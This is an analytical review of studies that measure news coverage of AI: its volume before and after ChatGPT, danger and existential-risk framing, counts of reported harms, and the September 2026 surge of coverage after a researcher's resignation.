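Felix Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (2026) covers the most recent period, from January 2025 to June 2026. Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets with Media Cloud, an open-source platform for analyzing news. About 10% of all stories mentioned AI, about 2% mentioned climate change, and only about 0.05% mentioned both. If the two subjects appeared independently, about 0.2% of stories (10% of 2%) would mention both, so mentions of AI are not spread evenly across the news.

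A single passing remark is enough for an article to count as mentioning AI, so Simon's 10% is an upper limit on the share of stories about AI in those outlets, and the true share may be far lower. The figure is also not comparable with Vicsek and colleagues' count, which includes only articles with AI as a main subject. Web searches can even return pages whose articles don't mention AI. When one team searched Google for AI articles, 4,525 of the 15,539 pages it retrieved mentioned AI only outside the article itself.

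### The size of the jump

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed before-and-after comparison, and the Google search was part of it. It covers the six months on either side of the launch. To capture what the general public reads, the researchers started with a list of the most visited news sites in English and dropped those that require a subscription, including *The New York Times*. That left 18 sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail*, *Forbes* and *The Times of India*. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

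According to the paper's abstract, media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly average in the paper rose only a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The average number of AI mentions per article also rose by a third, from 8.8 to 11.8, which suggests that more of the articles were mainly about AI.

Even the sixfold figure may be too high. The authors acknowledge signs that Google favors recent pages, and they collected the articles in June 2023, just after the second period ended. If Google found 80% of the later articles but only 60% of the earlier ones, the real growth would be about 4.8-fold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. The authors take this to mean that the site had barely covered AI before, but the search may have missed older articles. The search terms could also have inflated the growth. One of the three,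 "ChatGPT", could not have appeared in any article before the launch, and the team did not search for the names of the image generators in the news in the summer of 2022.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, covered the same twelve months without using Google, which makes their study a useful check. They searched Muck Rack, a media database, for headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They found 273 in the six months before the launch and 1,409 in the six months after, or 5.2 times as many. Their search terms also included product names, but the image generators Dall-E and Midjourney were among them. Only *The Guardian* appears in both studies. Coverage across the half-year after the launch therefore seems to have been about five or six times what it was before. It was still rising when the period ended, from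 44 headlines in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023, so "tenfold" fits the last month better than the average.

### Semantic frames

Reading 49,120 sentences was impractical, so Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels semantic frames, which are different from news frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. Linguists have compiled hundreds of these frames in a database called FrameNet.

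One sentence in the corpus reads "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" calls up the frame *Warning*, and the program fills that frame's *Speaker* role with "artists" and its *Topic* role with "against using AI-generated images". Most sentences call up several frames, and the corpus yielded 420,155 in total.

This method gives more information than a word count because it records what role AI plays. In a sentence about a chatbot that warns its user, for example, AI is the *Speaker*. But the frame alone doesn't show whether AI is the danger, since "Doctors warn that patients will die unless hospitals adopt AI" also contains a *Warning*. The program also skipped sentences that refer to AI only as "it" or "the technology", so it missed some of the coverage of AI.

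The authors conclude that experts and political leaders became more central after the launch, based on increases in two frames. *Statement*, which covers saying and reporting, rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all frames, and *Leadership*, which covers positions of power, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Both are indirect evidence. *Leadership* includes chief executives as well as presidents and lawmakers, and the authors' example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They did not check who made the statements, and some of the new speakers were chatbots. Zai and colleagues' program had also greatly overestimated politicians' part in the debate by counting people whom articles only mentioned. The figures do show that articles contained more quotation and more references to people in charge of companies, agencies or countries.

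The subject matter also changed. Frames for texts, such as essays, emails and books, rose from 1.1% to 1.6%, while frames for pictures and films fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. ChatGPT had replaced image generators, which were the main novelty of mid-2022.

### More talk of danger

Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger using 19 frames related to risk, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% after it. Part of that increase may have occurred because articles contained more sentences about AI, which gave more chances to find a danger frame. But danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and this measure doesn't automatically increase with the number of sentences.

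About four fifths of the overall increase came from two frames. The share for *Warning* tripled, and the share for *Risky situation*, which covers words like "risk" and "unsafe", nearly doubled. The shares for weapons, killing and attacks did not change significantly, so journalists were not reporting proportionally more violence involving AI.

Because a danger frame doesn't show what the danger is, two of the researchers each read 400 sentences that contained one, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences according to one researcher and 31% according to the other. Afterward, the figures were 64% and 67.5%. Sentences in which AI helped against a danger, such as by detecting fraud, fell from 28% and 29% to 17.5% and 14.5%. The two researchers agreed on about 80% of the sentences in each period, which is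 moderate agreement, but the changes after the launch were much larger than the differences between the two researchers' figures.

They also sorted the dangers by kind. The table gives the number of sentences out of 200, with the first coder's count before the slash and the second coder's after it.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Broad or unspecified | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
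| Existential risk | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

The paper attributes the shift mainly to particular misuses of AI, such as fraud, and secondly to vague worry, but its counts suggest the reverse. Sentences about crime and cheating increased by 8 in one coder's count and 12 in the other's, while those about broad or unspecified dangers increased by 30 and 29. Existential risk grew from about 11% to 17% of all danger sentences, but shrank from a third to a quarter of those in which AI was the danger.

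For general news readers, the change in the volume of coverage mattered far more than the change in its content. The number of articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month (37.7% of 132) to about 377 (44.8% of 842). That is 7.6 times as many, although their share of coverage grew by only about a fifth. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%, but the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100.

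### From "AI thinks" to "AI said"

Ryazanov and colleagues also counted sentences that described AI in humanlike terms by giving it a role that normally belongs to a person, such as thinker or speaker. The number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences mentioning AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%.

Much of the fall is due to a single cliché from 2022, when many sites ran articles in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age. Depending on the coder, 42 to 48 of the 190 earlier sentences used this cliché, compared with 11 to 17 of 200 sampled later ones. Without these sentences, the shares would be about 2.5% before the launch and 2.2% after it.

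The kind of human behavior that writers attributed to AI did change. One coder counted 11 sentences about AI communicating before ChatGPT and 40 after, and the other counted 19 and 53, as reporters began to write that AI "said" something or that they had "asked" it a question. The coders agreed on how humanlike a sentence made AI seem for only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. One coder, a computer scientist, tended to read "learning" as a technical term, while the other, a social scientist, more often read it as a comparison with people. The method also did not count human names and pronouns, such as "she" for a chatbot.

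### An index of anxiety

Sanguinetti and Palomo consider positive and negative tone less important than whether journalists describe AI realistically. They use the term AI anxiety for the unease that articles convey when they present AI as an alien force, independent of the people who build it. To measure it, they used programs to record features of each of their 1,682 headlines, including whether AI was the one acting, whether its verb was one normally used for people, how many words referred to the future or to uncertainty, and how many people, places or organizations it named. They also asked GPT-4o whether each headline presented AI as dehumanizing, uncontrollable, dangerous or likely to make people obsolete. They kept nine features and combined them with principal component analysis, a technique that finds which features tend to vary together and reduces them to a few scores. They then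 added three of these scores and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 10, which gave each headline's anxiety level.

The index rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT's launch. It fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. The authors argue that newspapers with little experience of AI rushed into the subject and covered it less carefully. At the *Münchner Merkur*, the number of headlines grew 38-fold and the index rose by 19%. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had covered AI steadily before the launch. Its headlines little more than doubled, and its index fell by 20%.

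The regional jump is probably smaller than it looks. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers, published 79 AI headlines before the launch. Judging by the reported growth rates, its share of regional headlines fell from about three quarters in that period to about a third in the next. If the regional score is an average over headlines, that drop alone would have raised it.

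The features' internal consistency, which shows how far they seem to measure the same thing, was also low, at 0.587. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some features are odd signs of anxiety. For example, a headline scores higher if it is easy to read. The simpler results on tone may be more trustworthy. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, but positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%.

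### A break or a drift

Both studies cover a single year, so they can't distinguish a sudden change from one already under way. Much else also happened in the six months after the launch, including an open letter with more than a thousand signatories that called for a pause in training powerful AI systems. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore make no formal claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language.

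Studies covering longer periods suggest that coverage had been growing more critical for years before ChatGPT. Nguyen and Hekman used a program to sort their articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The group about government and regulation grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. References to risks such as biased data and surveillance also became more common, and the tone grew more negative over the decade. Nguyen and Hekman call the groups frames, but most are topics, such as "A.I. & Healthcare". Some of the growing criticism could therefore reflect more articles on regulation rather than harsher articles on every subject.

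In his University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) tested directly for a break in tone. The thesis covers 14,752 news and magazine articles from 14 American outlets, all containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Paluch measured tone with LIWC, a program that compares an article's words with lists of positive and negative words. He had predicted that tone would become more positive over the seven years, but it became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year. The total change, about 0.22 standard deviations, is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an article from the end of the period would be more negative than one from the beginning about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

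Paluch then compared the trend in tone in the 30 days before ChatGPT's launch with the trend in the 30 days after it. He found no significant change overall, but the trend turned upward in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downward in right-leaning ones. He did find a downward turn after the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in May 2020. But that model was known mainly to specialists at the time, so other news that month may explain the change.

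This is weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference, because the 30 days ended in December 2022, before most of the surge in coverage and the warnings of spring 2023. The search phrase may also have missed part of the change, because writers could increasingly say "AI" or "ChatGPT" without spelling out "artificial intelligence". The studies fit a slow decline in tone that began well before the launch, followed by a faster increase in warnings during the first half of 2023. Nobody has yet tested for both trends with one method over the whole period.

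### Gloomier in tone, more hopeful about the future

Paluch also measured how articles talked about the future, using word lists for hopeful and fearful foresight. For each article, he calculated:

foresight index = z(share of hopeful words) − z(share of fearful words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations an article is above or below the average. The index rose by 0.026 a year, almost as much as tone fell. So the articles became slightly more negative overall, while their language about the future became slightly more hopeful.

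A single article can have both a negative tone and a high foresight index. Suppose a newspaper reports that novelists have sued an AI company for copying their books. Words such as "sued", "stolen" and "damages" make the tone negative. Near the end, the company promises that its next system will help scientists discover new medicines, which raises the foresight index. A cheerful product review from 2018 with no mention of the future would have a more positive tone but a lower foresight index. As AI came into wider use, reporters had more actual failures, lawsuits and disputes to write about, while companies and governments continued to make promises. The articles from 2021–22 that Vicsek and colleagues studied showed a similar contrast between the present and the future.

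The two trends can also come from different articles. Reports on regulation may have become more negative while reports on investment became more hopeful, and an average would combine them. In Paluch's figures, tone fell by similar amounts in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, but hopeful foresight rose mainly in the centrist ones, so the trends don't always go together. Both measures count words without regard to context, so small changes like these could also reflect a change in subject matter, such as more articles about medicine.

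João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Journalists expressed fascination with ChatGPT, but they also compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies, even when the articles weren't hype, and that reporters should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it. Hopeful and fearful articles can both assume that AI is inevitable, so a tone score or a count of danger words would not detect this assumption.

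Paganoni and Becerra's *Reframing Datafication* (2026) describes another long-term shift, from "big data" to AI as the dominant technology story. The study combined a topic model with close reading of 836 English-language articles from October 2019 to July 2024 and 826 Spanish-language ones from December 2020 to July 2024, and drew on the pair's earlier work on big data. Writers had described data in terms of nature, as a flood or as the new oil, but they compared AI to human minds. They presented big data mostly as a tool for organizations, whereas articles on AI often addressed ordinary users. The main fear also changed. Stories about big data warned that companies would spy on people, and stories about AI added that machines could fabricate convincing falsehoods or even threaten humanity. Paganoni and Becerra suggest that companies may have adopted the term AI partly because privacy scandals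 had damaged the reputation of big data.

Their corpus can't show how common any of this was. They took at most 100 stories from each source, so a newspaper that published thousands of AI articles counts about as much as one that published a few hundred. For the Spanish articles, they relied on the newspapers' own search engines, which favored recent stories about AI and ChatGPT. The study is better evidence of which ideas circulated than of when they spread.

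### What is measured for 2025 and 2026

All the content findings so far come from articles published in 2024 or earlier. Simon's data for 2025 and 2026 measure only the volume of coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, examines the volume, tone, sources and framing of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. All of those headlines appeared after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't provide a before-and-after comparison by themselves.

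The other recent figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to businesses. Its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies in 12,000 articles from 2025, more than five times Anthropic's share. CARMA's report on the first half of 2026, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), analyzed 6,006 articles and put optimistic coverage at 47%, down from 57% in 2025. Productivity remained a dominant theme, but articles dealt more than before with governance, cybercrime, lawsuits and military uses.

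That decline matches the direction of the academic findings, but it is weaker evidence. CARMA has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their reputations need attention, and its report includes advice for communications staff. The report also compares a full year with half a year, and the number of national markets it covers rose from 37 to 45. If journalists in the added countries wrote more critically about AI, the optimistic share would have fallen without any outlet changing its coverage.

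The dates of the articles in each study are as follows.

| Study | Dates of the articles | What the researchers analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2010 – 2024 | Number of articles with AI as a main subject in three American dailies |
| Nguyen and Hekman | January 2010 – May 2021 | 3,098 articles from four outlets |
| Paluch | January 2018 – December 2024 | 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets |
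| Paganoni and Becerra | October 2019 – July 2024 (English); December 2020 – July 2024 (Spanish) | 1,662 articles from 21 sources |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 – September 2023 | Coverage in three newspapers |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 31, 2022 – May 31, 2023 | 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 1, 2022 – May 31, 2023 | 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers |
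| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024 – July 2025 | 20,581 headlines |
| CARMA (vendor) | January – December 2025 | 12,000 articles from 500 outlets |
| Simon | January 2025 – June 2026 | Share of stories that mention AI in more than 1,600 outlets |
| Sanchis (vendor) | January – June 2026 | 6,006 articles from 500 outlets |

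## Studies that count which harms are reported, from job loss to extinction

A tone score doesn't show which harms journalists write about. Articles on a biased hiring program, a round of layoffs and human extinction may all score as equally negative, but critics who accuse the press of spreading doom object only to the last kind. The broadest count of harms comes from the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues. Among articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that reported some harm from AI, about a quarter mentioned economic harm, which includes job loss, and 7% mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

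### Harms in 27 countries

The sample is less global than its number of countries suggests. All the articles are in English. Of the 42,853 that the researchers managed to download, 43% came from the United States, 12% from India and 11% from Britain. France supplied 217 articles and Iceland six, and none came from Latin America.

GPT-4o did most of the reading, in stages. It first identified 32,439 articles that described an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect in those articles, whether the harm had already happened or only might happen. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, about three per article.

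Two of the authors sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started from a list of AI risks that other researchers had published, based on eight government policies and 16 company policies. They added 16 categories for harms that the press reported but the list lacked, including existential and environmental risks. GPT-4o then assigned every summary in the corpus to one category. The authors merged the categories into 12 broad groups and reported how many articles mentioned each of the six groups that GPT-4o was best at finding.

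| Group | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles reporting a harm | Share of all 42,853 downloaded articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Economic harm, deception, political misuse, authoritarian use, defamation, damage to journalism | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| – economic harm only | Jobs, financial systems, trading | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| – deception only | Fraud, manipulation, misrepresenting people | 18.5% | 7.0% |
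| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, free expression, copyright, crime | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Emotional harm, over-reliance, loss of human qualities | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, sexual deepfakes, extremism | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Human extinction, collapse of civilization | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining, emissions | 1.9% | 0.7% |

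The first column of percentages comes from the paper, and the second shows them recalculated as shares of the larger base. An article can count in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

"Societal" is a confusing name for the largest group. About half of its articles mention an economic harm, and many of the rest concern fraud or fake political content. A report on a swindler who used a faked video would count as societal, but a report on a bank's program that rejected Black applicants would not, because discrimination belongs to the legal group. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles reporting a harm, and privacy in 13.6%.

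Among articles reporting a harm, societal harms were the most common and legal ones the second most common in every region. In North America, 50.9% of these articles mentioned a societal harm and 6.7% an existential one. The existential share was 9.0% in both Europe and the Middle East, where the societal shares were 52.2% and 43.0%. Africa had the highest societal share, at 55.6%, and the lowest existential share. Like the worldwide figures, these are not shares of all AI coverage. The regions are also narrower than their names suggest, since Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the downloaded European articles and Israel supplied 92% of the Middle Eastern ones. If Middle Eastern articles reported harms about as often as the others did, that region's 9.0% existential share is only about 50 articles.

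In the same study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% versus 2.4%).

### How far to trust the shares

GPT-4o's mistakes made most of these shares too high. In the hand-coded sample, it found 36 of the 38 existential harms but also gave that label to about 12 summaries that belonged elsewhere, an overcount of roughly a quarter. It overcounted societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety harms by 15% to 21%, while its labels for environmental harm matched the coders' exactly. One cause is that GPT-4o assigned some kind of harm to nearly all of the 97 summaries, out of 1,060, that the two coders judged to describe none. It labeled only about five of them correctly.

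If the same error rates hold for whole articles, the true share for existential harm is closer to 6% than 7%, or a little over 2% of the downloaded articles. The ranking of the groups would hardly change, because the errors are in the same direction and most gaps between groups are wide.

The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in another category's definition. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name, since it identified almost all the existential harms, but the wrong definition may still account for some of the 12 false labels.

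The six groups also leave out many ordinary problems with AI. System and operational risks, which include malfunctions, security holes, unsafe self-driving vehicles and bad medical advice, made up 14% of all summaries, more than any group except the societal and legal ones. GPT-4o found only about half of the examples of these risks in the hand-coded sample, so the published results do not include how many articles mentioned them. A reader who knows only the published shares might conclude that journalists seldom wrote about AI systems failing.

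Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press was more concerned with tangible harms in the present than with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their counts, economic harm appeared in three and a half times as many articles as existential risk. But the counts don't show whether most of the harms were present ones, because a summary of a forecast that AI will eliminate millions of jobs goes into the same economic category as a summary of a layoff last week. To test the conclusion, someone would have to sort the summaries again by whether the harm had occurred.

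The shares also combine 34 months of coverage, from eleven months before ChatGPT's release to nearly two years after it, so a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction would barely change them.

### Why there is no good count of job stories

The 25.3% for economic harm is a rough upper limit on the share of stories about lost jobs. At most about a quarter of the articles reporting a harm, and a tenth of all the downloaded ones, mentioned a threat to employment. The real figure is lower, since the category also covers harms such as trading programs that distort market prices, but the published results don't show how much lower. A few job stories may also have been counted in other categories. For example, a story about an illustrator who complains that software trained on her drawings has taken her clients could count under copyright.

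Other teams group jobs with different topics. Before ChatGPT, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen studied the framing of AI and automation together in American newspapers, which made sense when most people thought of the subject as robots in factories. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues put employment in one category with inequality, culture and the environment. Roe and Perkins counted forecasts of job loss as "impending danger", along with talk of annihilation. These choices are reasonable for the questions each team asked, but nobody can separate the topics within a category without going back to the articles.

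Topic models also make harms hard to count, because they group articles by vocabulary and can put harms and benefits in the same topic. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) sorted coverage into 19 topics, including one on job market trends that covered a predicted rise in jobs involving AI and advice on using AI at work. The topic also included some discussion of people losing their jobs, but this was not a dominant subject.

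Two counts appear to contradict each other. In the sentences about danger that Ryazanov and colleagues read from the six months after ChatGPT's launch, existential risk accounted for about 17% and jobs for 5.5% or 8%, depending on the coder. Extinction was at least twice as common as jobs, whereas in the 27-country study it was far less common than economic harm. The most likely explanation is how each team found its material. Ryazanov and colleagues looked only at sentences that contained a word for danger, such as "warn" or "unsafe". The coders would never have seen a sentence such as "The bank will replace 300 clerks with software". Writing about layoffs often doesn't use such words, which are almost unavoidable in writing about extinction. The Ryazanov figures therefore understate job coverage.

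The figure that best isolates job loss is from before ChatGPT, when Vicsek and colleagues found that only five of 208 articles mentioned a fear of mass job losses. Since then, nobody appears to have published a sound count of stories about job loss, layoffs or productivity in general news. A useful count would separate layoffs that employers have announced, forecasts of future losses, and reports that AI has made workers more productive, because a single article on "AI and jobs" may contain any of them. Researchers would also have to specify whether they counted articles or events, since one large company's layoffs can produce hundreds of articles.

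*AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 of the research publications cited most widely in news articles and opinion pieces about AI and jobs. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, so the cited research as a whole is less alarming than the headlines TechEquity reproduces. TechEquity argues that the direst predictions attract the most attention. That may well be right, but its tally counts each publication equally, however often journalists cite it. If they cited those 13 ten times as often as the other 15, readers would get a much more alarming impression than the tally suggests.

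*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) states that mainstream coverage tends to favor the views of employers and technology companies over those of workers. But it cites a 2018 source for this, and its own data are posts on the social network X. Neither shows how newspapers have reported layoffs since ChatGPT's release.

Measures of AI's effect on jobs so far also differ. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had had no effect on employment, and almost as many said the same of productivity.

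*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites an estimate that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by up to 16% since generative AI became widespread. The paper attributes the fall more to a hiring freeze than to mass layoffs. It also describes AI washing, in which executives credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors like that explanation. Company announcements can therefore overstate the layoffs that AI has caused. A layoff is also easier to report than a hiring freeze because it has a date, a number and people to interview. News about AI and work could thus exaggerate layoffs and neglect the fall in hiring, though this is a guess without a count of the stories.

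### Risk in Swedish opinion pages

Opinion pages give a different view of the debate because their writers choose which risk to argue about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 25, 2023. The search returned 318 pieces, but only 74 were about AI. The others mentioned it in passing, as in an article on defense research that listed AI beside cybersecurity and robotics.

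Three researchers, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 pieces among themselves and recorded a risk only if it was part of a piece's main argument. They classed concrete problems, such as police use of facial recognition that works badly on some racial groups, as short-term risks, and hypothetical or existential ones as long-term risks. They found 31 pieces about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. The paper says that most pieces had no central argument about risk, but by its own count 42 of the 74 (57%) did.

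The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and those about short-term risks increased the most. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that the Swedish debate has put more emphasis on short-term risks since ChatGPT's launch. But their evidence is a chart of running totals, on which every line steepens when the whole debate grows. The chart shows that many more articles about short-term risks appeared in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they took up a larger share of the debate.

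Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, more than any other group. According to the paper's text, people from companies wrote 15 and politicians 14, but its breakdown by type of risk adds up to 16 and 12. The paper argues that an academic elite, rather than a political one, is leading the debate. It describes this as notable because Swedish parties have traditionally led public opinion on technical questions. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, voters followed the parties' views on computers and robots.

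The finding applies to opinion pages, where academics have an advantage. A professor who wants to warn the public about AI has few better outlets, while a minister can hold a press conference and appear in the news section. A study of news reports might find politicians more prominent. It would also include journalists, who supplied most of the interpretation in the articles that Zai and colleagues coded.

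Long-term risk had very few advocates in Sweden. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about it, and mixed teams from universities and companies wrote two more. No politician or representative of a nongovernmental organization wrote one. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11, so coverage of existential risk on these pages depended heavily on one person. None of the computer scientists made a long-term risk their main argument. One of the paper's co-authors had contributed two of the 74 pieces, which her colleagues coded, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

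Work was a small subject here too, with five pieces mainly about the labor market. Their writers disagreed about whether AI would create jobs or make it harder for young people to find their first one. Another piece argued that fears of mass unemployment were unfounded. The paper does not report how often two coders would have agreed on a piece, and with numbers this small, coding a few pieces differently would noticeably change the percentages.

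### Mentions, warnings and whole stories about extinction

In the Swedish study, 15% of the pieces were mainly about long-term risk. In the 27-country study, only 7% of the articles reporting a harm mentioned existential risk at all. Part of the gap comes from comparing opinion pieces with news, but the studies also used different counting rules. GPT-4o could put an article in the existential category based on one sentence, while the Swedish coders ignored anything outside the main argument.

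An article can mention extinction in passing, quote someone's warning about it, or make it the main subject, and a single percentage does not distinguish among these. A report on an AI company's finances, for example, might note in one clause that its founders fear the technology. A quoted warning gives the idea more space but attributes it to someone. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers a man's resignation and presents the danger as his reason for leaving. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) makes the danger its main subject. It reports that critics accuse the companies of hyping their products, but argues that it would be reckless not to take the insiders seriously.

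Some articles discuss extinction at length to object to the subject. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and military uses of AI. A word search would count her column along with the Axios article. Researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of extinction distracts people in this way.

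Databases of AI harms have to make a similar decision. The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, collects news reports and sorts them into incidents, where AI has done harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) has an AI-generated label that classes the resignation as a hazard, since nobody had been hurt. Counting only incidents would leave out almost everything written about extinction.

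*The New York Times* was publishing more about loss of control well before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of the newspaper's AI coverage. The study found that concern about losing control of AI had grown, as had hope for benefits such as better healthcare. The paper also describes a proposal by Gilardi and colleagues to sort AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Sorting stories by narrative is a better way to find those built around a risk than searching for the word "extinction".

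### The wave of 2023

Extinction became a popular subject in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models. In June, *TIME* magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites this cover and several lurid headlines from the period, including one that compared future robots to the Terminator. It describes the media as flooded with doomsday scenarios but gives no count.

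As a rough estimate from Ryazanov and colleagues' figures, their corpus contained about 13 times as many sentences about existential risk from AI in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. This estimate multiplies three changes. The number of sentences about AI grew about sevenfold, the share of all frames that were about danger grew by about a quarter, and the share of danger sentences about existential risk, among those the coders read, grew by about half. The true increase was probably smaller, since the researchers' Google search favored recent pages. The last of the three figures also comes from only a few dozen sentences in each period.

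Even so, most articles about AI in those months had nothing to do with extinction. Fewer than half of the articles after the launch contained any danger frame. The corpus ends on May 31, 2023, just before the *TIME* cover appeared.

Allaham and colleagues cite earlier work that also found little evidence that the press gave in to doomsday rhetoric. Some of that work predates ChatGPT, and their own sample ends in October 2024, so it cannot show what happened in September 2026.

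### The surge of September 2026

Early that month, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. By September 9, his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with posts about earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in the first 48 hours. Coxon's post therefore had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, although the counts cover different lengths of time.

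These numbers measure attention on one social network, not the number of news articles. Lichtenberg mistakenly refers to over 100 million accounts, but the same person can see a post several times. The numbers do show that the response was unusual, because the message was not new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the field, had given a similar warning when he left Google in May 2023.

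Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that opposition to data centers had made the public more willing to believe bad news about AI companies. Polls showed a majority turning against the centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned and well before Coxon did. The other is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. News coverage could have contributed to a cascade or followed one, and view counts are not enough to tell which.

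Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, reports that all three American broadcast networks treated the danger from AI as the top story in mid-September. He writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias, and accuses ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears in support of regulation that would benefit the industry. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion piece for Fox News, likewise calls the networks' coverage a panic and compares it with their reporting on global warming.

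Critics of the technology industry made a similar complaint from the other side of the debate. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writes that the industry persuaded reporters to spend weeks falsely telling the public that software was about to kill everyone. He agrees that the rushed adoption of AI could kill many people, but thinks the coverage was about something else. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in *The Irish Times*, was milder and found that the coverage left readers without enough answers. The radio program *On the Media* devoted an episode, WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the argument itself.

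Critics who disagree about almost everything else agreed that extinction was suddenly all over the news. Their agreement is decent evidence that the coverage was prominent but poor evidence of how much there was, because critics notice the lead item on the evening news and not the 20 articles that day about chip prices and new chatbots. They also don't distinguish reports that Coxon had given a warning from reports that treated the warning as true, although their accusation depends on that distinction.

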